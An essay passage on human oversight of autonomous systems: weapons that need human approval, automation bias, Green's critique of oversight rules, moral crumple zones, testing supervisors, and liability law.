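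Suppose a commander launches a drone to search an area for enemy radars and attack any it finds. An hour later, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital. The commander made a considered judgment at launch, but it didn't take the hospital into account. A smaller area and a shorter search would make such a change less likely, and a live video link would let the commander call off the attack.

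Military planners have two practical objections to requiring that link. The first is that an operator may have too little time to approve each interception. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds, so if ten arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each. The second is that enemies jam radio signals, so a weapon that needs constant approval may stop working when it is most needed. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may continue against targets an operator has already chosen, but it must not choose new ones.

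The argument about speed is strong for a ship defending itself against missiles, but much weaker for an attack on people or buildings where the commander could wait. It also doesn't show that a five-second approval is worth having. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which could work with very little human input, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for the US Army, partly blamed the crews' uncritical trust in the automation and their inadequate training. An operator was present, but had little time and no good basis for disagreeing with the machine.

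Some opponents of autonomous weapons would still object to them if the machines became more accurate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Supporters of the weapons reply that machines don't kill out of fear or revenge, and might harm fewer civilians. Fewer civilian casualties would address the concern about errors but not Heyns's objection. His objection also gives little support to a rule that somebody must press a button, if that person has no time to consider whom they are about to kill.

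### Rules that expect too much of people

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which. In earlier experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people used an algorithm to help judge the risk that defendants would reoffend, and they couldn't reliably evaluate the accuracy of its predictions or their own.

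Green's other criticism is that oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a feeding arm would injure a diner once in 1,000 bites. A regulator would probably reject it for unsupervised use, but might approve it if a carer held a stop button. If the carer prevented half the injuries, the arm would still injure a diner once in 2,000 bites, and it would be on the market only because the rule required a carer.

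Most of Green's evidence concerns officials who use advice from software, so it may not apply equally to robots. A person can more easily see that a forklift is heading for someone than that a risk score is wrong. But an official can spend an hour on a case, while someone supervising a moving robot may have a second. Green's criticism therefore seems strongest where a rule relies on a person to react quickly and weaker where the machine can stop and wait.

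### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing, and with confusing information. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Calling this pilot error is accurate but leaves out the design and training that made the error more likely.

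The Tempe crash followed a similar pattern. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no charges. Under Elish's argument, the driver can still be to blame, but punishing her did not address Uber's part in the crash. A rule that requires a person for accountability can therefore make it harder to hold anyone else accountable.

### Testing the supervisors

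Green would still allow people to oversee machines, but he proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review the agency's case before it goes ahead. The same burden of proof could apply to a company that uses human supervision as a selling point for its robot.

It is not yet clear what such evidence should look like. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), how to define effective oversight under the AI Act, or a good enough understanding of a system's limits by its supervisors, is still an unsolved problem. A checklist can show that a stop button exists and that the carer took a course, but not that the carer would press the button in time.

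A more direct test would introduce faults and count how many the supervising carer catches. To be 95 per cent confident that the carer catches at least nine in ten, an inspector would need to see 29 catches in a row. If the robot made one error in 1,000 bites and served 60 bites a day, 29 real errors would take about 16 months. The inspector would therefore have to introduce faults more often than they normally occur, but people are better at noticing common problems than rare ones. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched images for tools, much as luggage screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. A short test full of faults would therefore make the carer look more reliable than they are.

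Airports deal with this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images during ordinary shifts and telling staff afterwards which ones were fake. Companies could similarly test supervisors who watch robots on a screen. Bainbridge's warning that deliberate failures destroy trust would matter less there, because the robot doesn't actually fail during the test. It would be harder to test a carer at the table without moving a real fork towards someone's mouth.

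### Time, authority and liability

A supervisor also needs working conditions that make intervention possible. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective supervisor must be able to influence the system, have access to the relevant information, have enough self-control to do the job, and intend to do it properly. Regulators can check many of the practical conditions behind these requirements, such as the length of a shift, the number of robots per person and the time available to respond. They can also check whether an employer penalises people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary. A forklift supervisor who loses a bonus for each one has a strong reason not to press the stop button.

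If a supervisor can't have enough time or authority to step in, the law can make the operator or maker liable instead. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, the company behind the self-driving system will be responsible for the way an approved car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for it. That person will still have other duties, such as taking over after a proper warning. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

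Liability can change a design before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a sensor that stops the fork would add €200 to the price of each feeding arm and prevent injuries that cost an average of €300 per arm. A maker who has to pay for the injuries saves €100 per arm by fitting the sensor, but if the carer has to pay, the maker saves €200 by leaving it out. Makers may not know the cost of injuries in advance, though, and injured people may not sue. Liability also can't satisfy people who believe a human should make the decision, because a company can pay for the harm a machine's choice causes without anyone having considered that choice.

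Makers who are liable for every injury might also give users less control. They might, for example, lock a feeding arm's resting position, which the community researcher changed at home to work around the camera's failures. Locking it would reduce the risk of a lawsuit but could leave a user like him unable to finish a meal.
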